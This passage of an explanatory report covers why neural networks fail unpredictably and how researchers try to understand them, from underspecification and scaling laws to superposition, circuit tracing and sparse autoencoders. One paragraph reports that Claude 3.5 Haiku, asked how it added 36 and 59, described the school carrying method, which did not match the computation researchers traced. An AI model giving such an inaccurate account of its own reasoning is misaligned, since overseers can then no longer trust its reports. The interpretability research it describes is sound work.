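| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks score almost the same on the ordinary test. On pixelated images the spread in scores is 24 times as large, so one network might get 15 per cent right and another 25 per cent. The ordinary score is little help in predicting which networks will do better on distorted images, since its correlations with the scores on those images are too weak to distinguish from zero.

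D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the original source. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data. The regression with two identical columns of Portuguese grades was a small example. In large networks, such models are connected to one another. Wilson describes experiments in which researchers joined separately trained networks by a continuous path of parameter settings and found that the training loss stayed close to zero along the whole path. The networks on the path are not rescaled copies of each other, and they make different predictions on test images.

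In the same experiment, pairs of the 50 networks gave different labels to an average of 16 per cent of the ordinary test images, despite having practically the same accuracy. At least one network in each pair was wrong about each of those images, and comparing their accuracies would not reveal which. On ObjectNet, they disagreed about 51 per cent of images. Scale reduced the problem but did not remove it. Retrained copies of a larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, disagreed on only 6.4 per cent of ordinary images, but their accuracy on images with changed contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

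The same effect appeared in medical systems. The researchers made ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random seed. The versions agreed closely on the four camera types in the training data. On a fifth type, their accuracy varied more than sampling error could easily explain, and two versions whose stated probabilities had been equally trustworthy on the familiar cameras now differed markedly in how trustworthy they were. The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied across versions within some skin types, but the variation looked like more than chance for only one type.

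In a language experiment, the researchers built 100 versions of a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between the models' choices and US employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Some failures outside the test set have causes other than underspecification. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that made the best use of its training data would have done the same, because the ink carried real information about the diagnosis, so retraining wouldn't have helped. With underspecification, one of the models that training could return may be good, but nothing in the procedure selects it. A stress test result therefore applies only to the network that was tested. If the company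 retrains the model with the same code and data, the new network may pass the old held-out test but fail the stress test.

### Predicting the loss of a larger model

Developers can nevertheless predict one thing about a network before they train it, which is its average loss. As Simon and colleagues describe, the final test loss within a family of designs follows a power law in the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computing. A common form of this scaling law for language models is

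L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula to more than 400 language models in 2022 and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens it gives

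1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.58

and for one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Improvement is steady, but halving the second term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about twelve times as much data. The largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters, so the second calculation is an extrapolation. The DeepMind team's analysis implied that existing large models had too many parameters for the data they were trained on, so the team built the 70-billion-parameter model, called Chinchilla. It outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing.

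However, the law is a summary of measurements, and nobody derived the exponents 0.34 and 0.28 from theory. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the published results in 2024, they got exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 and a floor of 1.82. The two versions differ by only 0.04 on the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, but they give different estimates of how much further the loss can fall and of the value of more data. Simon and colleagues list several explanations for the power laws, such as the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, and report that no framework can yet predict the exponents across realistic settings. So a developer with a new design or a new kind of data has to train a series of small models and measure them.

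The predicted loss also doesn't determine what the model will be able to do. It is an average over every token, and the tokens that matter for a particular task may be rare. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the number in a medicine's dose. If the probability a model gives to the right number falls from 0.5 to 0.01, its average loss rises by ln(50)/10,000, or about 0.0004. That change is too small to notice on a scaling curve, and a tiny improvement on ordinary prose would cancel it.

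Some researchers have looked for a second law that predicts task performance from loss. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined the published data in 2025 and found that a simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. For the remaining tasks, a developer may be able to predict the next model's loss to two decimal places but not whether the model will be able to do the task.

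### Choosing a learning rate in advance

Theory has had a clearer success with learning rates. The best learning rate for a small network is usually too high for a large one, and trying several on a model that costs millions of dollars to train is impractical.

The reason is visible in the last layer. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 100 activations, each equal to 1, and is too low. If the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −1, one step with a learning rate of 0.001 raises every weight by 0.001 and the output by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. In a network with 10,000 such activations, the same step raises the output by 10, which may be far too much. Dividing the learning rate by 100 brings the change back to 0.1.

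Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the correct adjustment for every layer, and the resulting set of rules is called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. Each learning rate is η₀ × width^c, where the exponent c comes from theory and the designer finds η₀ by trial on a small model. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took about 7 per cent as much compute as the training.

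Unlike the exponents in scaling laws, these come from mathematics, by working out what happens as a network's width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues explain that all sensible choices of exponents lead to one of two outcomes. In the "lazy" one, each weight barely moves during training, so the network's internal activations stay close to their random starting values. In the "rich" one, the activations change and the network learns features of the data. μP is the choice that ensures the rich outcome. But a proof about infinite width doesn't establish how wide a real network must be for the theory to apply. Transfer works better at ordinary widths than the theory can fully account for, and researchers have only begun to explain why.

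### The case for "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues take results like these as signs of a coming science, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with the branches of physics. They give five lines of evidence for it. Scaling laws are part of the one on simple empirical laws, μP is part of the one on hyperparameters, and the infinite-width limit is part of a third.

A fourth is that some simplified networks can be solved exactly. If a designer removes the relus from a network, its output is a product of weights times the input. When the product u of two equal weights has to match a pattern of strength s in the data, and the training steps are very small, u grows at the rate 2u(s − u). Starting from 0.001, it gets halfway to a pattern of strength 4 after about 1.04 units of time, but takes 3.45 units to get halfway to a pattern of strength 1. The network therefore learns the strongest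 patterns first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, which may be part of the preference that Wilson describes.

Another empirical law is that when a real network is trained on all its data at once, the curvature of the loss drifts towards 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, training becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds this limit. In the one-parameter example at the start of this report, the loss was (2w − 6)², which has a curvature of 8. Each step multiplied the distance between w and 3 by 1 − 8η, or 0.6 with the learning rate of 0.05. If η were above 0.25, the factor would be below −1 and w would swing further from 3 at every step. In real networks, the swings push the weights into flatter regions, which keeps the curvature near the limit. Theorists can now predict the course of such training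 closely.

The last line of evidence is that different networks end up alike. Image generators with quite different designs produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. The internal representations of language models and vision models grow more similar as the models improve, though a 2026 study found that this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. If the resemblance is real, a theory tested on one kind of network has a better chance of applying to others.

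Sceptics object that able people have looked for such a theory for decades without finding it. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are inexpensive, and that other sciences also took decades. Another complaint is that theorists understand only toy models, to which they reply that partial theories, such as μP, already help with large ones. Some critics think we need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues agree that we need one, but say we also need an account of how networks learn from data. Others care about high-level behaviour, such as a model's goals, which equations about weights seem too fine-grained to capture. Simon and colleagues concede much of this point. They compare learning mechanics to physics, research on a network's internal mechanisms to biology and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and expect to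 need all three.

The remaining objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. The paper's forecast that human experts will stay involved could easily be wrong. Its better answer is that people who oversee AI systems will want an explanation they can follow, whether a person or an AI finds it.

The replies make a fair case that a theory is possible, but it may not tell an engineer when to trust a model, because the theory they foresee describes aggregates and average cases. They say that tracking individual parameters in practical systems seems "all but hopeless", and they suggest a theory like the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure in a tank very accurately without following any one molecule. A scaling law likewise gives the average loss over a trillion tokens, but a driver approaching a foggy junction needs to know whether the model will interpret one particular image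 correctly.

Nguyen (2026), of Google DeepMind, is less hopeful about the same field in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigour: clear concepts, scientific understanding, and reliable performance in practice. Deep learning has advanced mainly through the third. Developers, who can iterate more freely than doctors or aircraft designers, can train a system directly on the measure they will judge it by, so they can improve it without knowing why it works.

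The two papers hardly disagree about the facts. Nguyen's examples of deep learning theories that make predictions well beyond the cases they were built on are infinite-width theory, with its rules for learning rates, and scaling laws. The papers differ in what they discuss alongside these successes. Nguyen observes that existing theory often can't specify in advance when a network will generalise or stay reliable, and that there is no robust general way to tell when an input lies outside the training distribution. Comparisons between training methods are also unreliable, since tuning the hyperparameters differently can change which method performs best.

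In aeronautics, testing confirms that an aircraft behaves within limits that engineers have already worked out from theory. Nguyen argues that for neural networks, testing has to substitute for that theory. A benchmark can do this only if its examples represent the conditions of use well enough, but engineers have little to guide their choice of examples without a theory of where networks fail.

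## Small networks whose inner workings can be checked

Even without a general theory of where networks fail, an engineer could try to work out what one network computes and use that to predict which inputs it will get wrong. In a small network, researchers can test such an explanation in detail, sometimes on every possible input. This work has produced a few nearly complete explanations and shown why most networks are so hard to interpret.

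### Storing five features in two numbers

One difficulty is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in networks small enough to draw. Each input was a list of features, which were numbers between 0 and 1 and often exactly 0. The network had to compress the list x into a shorter list h and then rebuild it:

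h = Wx

x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and b is a list of constants called biases.

In the simplest case, one number stores two features, with h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is present, h is positive, and if only the second is present, h is negative, so the network can rebuild either one correctly. But if both are fully present, h is 0 and the network rebuilds neither. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if the two features rarely occur together.

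Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two numbers. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent absence, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

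Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 is fully present and the others are absent, the signal for each feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of feature 1:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from feature 1 | 0° | 72° | 144° | 144° | 72° |
| Signal before the relu | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After the relu, no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
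| After the relu, bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The relu removes the negative overlaps without side effects. A negative bias removes the small positive ones but also makes feature 1 too weak, which the network can partly correct by lengthening the directions. In a network without the relu, negative overlaps do as much harm as positive ones, and Elhage and colleagues show that such a network never benefits from storing extra features.

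The scheme fails when several features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both fully present, each has a signal of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 before the bias. Feature 2, which is absent, lies between them and gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, about three times the signal of either feature that is present. If each feature occurs independently 10 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent of inputs contain two or more. If each occurs 1 per cent of the time, about one input in 1,000 does. Such a network can therefore do well on a held-out test and still fail on rare combinations that the test hardly includes.

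The pentagon also shows why one neuron may serve several features. With the directions above, the first of the two hidden neurons has an activation of 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. An activation of 0.31 might mean that feature 2 is fully present, or feature 5, or that feature 1 is weakly present. A weight leading out of this neuron passes on a mixture of all five features, so it can't be interpreted as concerning just one. This mixing, unlike the parameter symmetries described earlier, is more than a choice between equivalent sets of weights. Rotating the pentagon changes the activations, but five features can't each have their own neuron when there are only two. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes the same point for any network with more features than neurons.

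Large layers can gain much more from superposition. A layer of n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that real networks may noisily simulate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. They chose the features in their experiments, but nobody has a list of the features in a real network. They say it is very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks.

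### Addition on a circle

Researchers have worked out almost the whole computation for one kind of small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

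The network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds their angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using a school identity:

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

A similar identity gives the sine. The output layer then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.

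One circle doesn't separate the answers reliably. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is only about 3 degrees from the correct one and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing parts of the network with the calculations it predicted. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency k. Substituting those formulas for those neurons raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, whereas removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

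The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues track learning that the test score didn't show. They did this by removing the five frequencies and measuring how much worse the network performed. The network first memorised its training examples and got most other pairs wrong. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the circular algorithm gradually formed, but the test loss hardly moved. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only later, as the penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. The researchers couldn't predict when this rise would come.

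The analysis took a great deal of manual work and was unnecessary for measuring the network's accuracy, since a computer can quickly try all 12,769 pairs. It also depended on choosing the right mathematics, because the weights look like noise until someone expresses them as sums of waves.

Choosing the wrong mathematics can hide a pattern. Networks trained to multiply instead of add seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they only appeared to because they had been analysed with waves suited to addition. The nonzero remainders after division by a prime are all powers of a single number. When the prime is 7, the powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. In terms of these exponents, the multiplication network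 also turned out to be adding on circles. Mathematicians already knew the right way to describe multiplication, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for recognising pedestrians.

### Several algorithms and several explanations

A complete explanation of one network may not apply to another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 59. Some networks used the method above, called the Clock. Others also placed the numbers on a circle but then took the midpoint between them, a method called the Pizza.

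A twelve-hour clock face shows how the Pizza method works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite give a weak signal.

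The networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent, while a Clock network with three got every sum right. Which algorithm a network used depended on its width and on how much it could use attention. Many networks used neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers and around a tenth of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles at all.

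All the intact networks in the main comparison had perfect validation accuracy, so the test score couldn't be used to tell the algorithms apart. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. This abstract description may help theorists, but an engineer would also want to know about the weakness with opposite pairs, which only some of the networks have.

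A single network can also have several explanations. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 with networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network's internal states.

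For example, a network can compute "exactly one of A and B is true" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same answer for every input, so testing the outputs can't show which one the network uses. As with the duplicated column of Portuguese grades, the ambiguity matters to an engineer only if the explanations differ on inputs nobody has checked.

### Splitting up the weights

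If one weight serves several features, the network's parameters might still divide into parts that each have a single job. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that two neurons have activations of 1 and 1 for a dog, and 1 and −1 for a cat. A layer with four weights can then be split as follows:

| | Weights in the first row | Weights in the second row |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Dog part | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
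| Cat part | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

For a dog, the cat part gives 1 − 1 = 0 in the first row and −1 + 1 = 0 in the second, so deleting it would not change the result. For a cat, the dog part gives zero. The 3 in the top left corner is the sum of 2 from the dog part and 1 from the cat part, and has no meaning of its own.

In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method of finding such parts. It looks for parts that add up to the original network and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training writes the mechanisms into them. Attribution-based parameter decomposition needed a lot of memory because each part was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter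 Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Like the dog and cat parts above, a rank-one piece responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output.

A matrix can be split in endless ways, so the method needs a demanding test of which pieces the network uses on a given input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train the decomposition against an adversary, a search procedure that looks for the most damaging way to delete some of the supposedly unused pieces and keep others. Deleting all of those pieces together would be a weaker test, because two pieces that each affect the output might cancel each other, and the output would then stay the same with both deleted.

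Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It split the model's 24 main weight matrices into pieces, 9,972 of which had any noticeable use. Processing each token required an average of 205 of these. Many respond to recognisable kinds of text, and two interact to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions, as a demonstration that such edits can have predictable effects.

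The explanation still performs well short of the original model. The model's loss was 2.71, and the sum of all the pieces had a loss of 2.72. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces needed for each token, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how strictly they defined "needed". The original model had reached those losses after 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so much of what it learned later depends on pieces that the method classifies as unnecessary. The adversary also did far more damage when it searched for longer. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to it isn't necessarily desirable, but the result makes it harder to rely on the list of needed pieces for an unusual input.

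### Networks with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a network to be easier to interpret, rather than trying to interpret an ordinary one after training. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

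The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network switched off. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training task. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another records which mark opened it, and an attention head copies that record to the place where the quotation ends.

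Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. The same two brackets among 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so we would expect the model to close just one, which is wrong. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a simple list should make the model predict two closing brackets when the list needs only one.

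Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of input, and the model made the predicted mistakes with the whole network switched on, not just the circuit. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Engineers want this kind of knowledge from a model's internals because it identifies, before any testing, a class of inputs on which the model will fail.

Even single weights are sometimes interpretable in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the word is *import* or *from*". They tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A rule passed if the first restoration undid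 at least three quarters of the damage and the second undid no more than a quarter.

By this standard, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable description. The share was 9.6 per cent in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5 per cent in an ordinary model of the same design and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a small general-purpose language model. The true shares may be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby words and not to their meaning. But the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does. They were also tested on text of the same kind as the training data, so it is unclear whether they would hold under distribution shift.

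Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable ones. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied closely. In preliminary work, they have also begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two sets of activations, and have used a sparse model to find changes that alter the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark.

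A small circuit can also be misleading. Drori (2026) confirmed in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tried the same kind of search on a nonsense task. The circuit had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this more than 95 per cent of the time, although there was no reason to expect the model to have learned such a rule. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

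Drori also looked at sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for the search, the two people were always a man and a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by detecting the sex of the first person, or by detecting the sex of the second and choosing the opposite. On sentences about two men or two women, the whole model gave the right word an average probability of 81 per cent. Many of the circuits gave it almost none, so they can't have been what the model was using, and anyone relying on them would have wrongly predicted that the model fails on such sentences.

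Drori concludes that the search method is at fault, not sparse training itself. Bushnaq and colleagues use an adversary to try to prevent a similar problem, in which the effects of deletions cancel out. Gao and colleagues' result for brackets is more convincing than a small circuit alone would be, because they tested its predictions on the whole model with new inputs.

### Estimating performance from the weights

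Researchers who understand a network should be able to learn more about its performance by studying its weights than by using the same amount of computation to run it on examples. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 with small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers, aiming to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs.

If there are four numbers, each from 0 to 63, a computer can run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This proves the network's exact accuracy, but the proof is long. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program then has to check only that larger numbers get more attention than smaller ones and that the copying works.

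Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. But the shorter proofs generally guaranteed an accuracy lower than the network's true accuracy. Every weight matrix contains small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover. A proof has to allow for their worst possible effect, and these allowances build up from one part of the network to the next. The verification tools described earlier have a similar difficulty when they bound each unit separately.

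The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, looks for estimates instead of proofs. An estimate can assume that irregularities without a pattern mostly cancel out. The group is especially interested in outputs too rare to find by sampling. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion inputs, a million tests will almost certainly miss it, but a widely used model may do it every day.

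In a 2025 paper, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. One method fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated to the rare output. Another, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the output more likely, ran the model on them and corrected the estimate for that selection. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary random sampling.

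In a later paper from the same group, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They studied fully connected networks with random weights, whose inputs are independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. For a single relu unit with one such input and a weight of 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by sampling with a typical error of 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples. For a unit with more inputs, the average can still be calculated from the weights. If there are two inputs with weights of 3 and 4, their weighted sum follows a bell curve five times as wide, so the average output is five times as large, about 1.99.

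Deeper layers are harder, because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues' method keeps a summary of the activations at each layer and uses the weights to calculate how the next layer changes it. The summary contains averages and correlations, and can also include higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. Adding these cumulants makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but requires more computing.

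For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was around 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given small error, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used ReLUs.

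The advantage was especially clear for rare events. One experiment estimated how often a particular internal value exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,700 random samples require, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. A random sample of that size would usually contain no such event, giving an estimate of zero. Wu and colleagues hope that developers could eventually use such estimates in training, so that a model learns to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training data.

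These networks were untrained, however, and training gives weights a structure that the method doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues think that handling this structure may require a record of how the weights changed during training. They conjecture that, with such a record, some calculation from the weights can always match sampling. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which may be available for board games or simulated physics. For road photographs, an engineer has only a collection of examples, and extending the method to that case is an open problem.

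## Attempts to read large language models

Large language models are harder to interpret than the small networks described above because they deal with almost every subject people write about. Most researchers who try start with the activations, which they can record while the model processes text, rather than the weights. They have found many recognisable features this way and traced parts of some computations, but they disagree about how much the results explain.

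### Turning activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. At a chosen layer, the model holds a list of numbers, x, for each token. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list of features, z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = relu(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that stands for one feature. Training minimises

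average of |x − x′|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The earlier pentagon, in which two neurons stored five features, shows what the second term does. When feature 2 is fully present, the two activations are 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder could represent them as 1 unit of feature 2, or as 1.62 units each of features 1 and 3, since both rebuild the same activations. The entries add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so training favours the first. This choice is usually correct if features rarely occur together. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at half strength, the autoencoder represents them as 0.31 units of feature 2, which is absent.

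The autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) are typical in size. For Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, they turn 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 are active at a time. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what those passages have in common. Because there are so many features, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions.

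### Tracing a sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't show. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the model's layers of neurons from their input instead of copying activations. Its features can therefore stand in for the neurons, and each one can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones.

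For a particular prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at those of the original model. They also add corrections, called error nodes, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to a later feature. The graph has an arrow for each contribution, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the less influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Researchers then group the remaining nodes by hand.

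Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. In one example, the model added 36 and 59. One path in the graph estimated the size of the answer and ended in a feature for sums near 92. Another path worked out the last digit, with a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 leading to one for sums ending in 5. The two paths combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which didn't match the computation the researchers had traced.

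The model needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs of digits, such as the feature for a 6 and a 9, because no single feature can detect a sum directly. Suppose a feature switches on when p(a) + q(b) is positive, where a and b are the numbers to be added. If it switches on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) is positive. The same four terms make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must also switch on for at least one of those, although neither sum is 5.

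A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. When they suppressed those for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although two numbers ending in 6 would give a sum ending in 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

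The same feature is active in some unexpected places. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Claude predict the year, 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing the feature with the one for a 9 and a 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

This kind of explanation suggests what mistakes to expect. If the rough path put the sum near 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten. An engineer can test all 10,000 two-digit sums, so the explanation would be more valuable for uses of addition that nobody can list in full, such as the citations. In those cases, the model must first recognise that it needs to add and identify which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues leave explaining that step to future work.

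### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An engineer can't assume that the model processes the other prompts in similar ways, especially since a model may be more likely to fail on inputs it handles in complicated ways.

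Error nodes are one reason for the gaps. They have no incoming arrows, so researchers can't trace what passes through them any further back. Their share of the computation varies from prompt to prompt, but running the replacement model without them gives an idea of what the features miss. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of test cases. Those cases excluded tokens that the original had got wrong or had predicted with at least 80 per cent confidence. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported a comparable drop in performance for an autoencoder with 16 million features. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

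Another limitation is that the method holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why.

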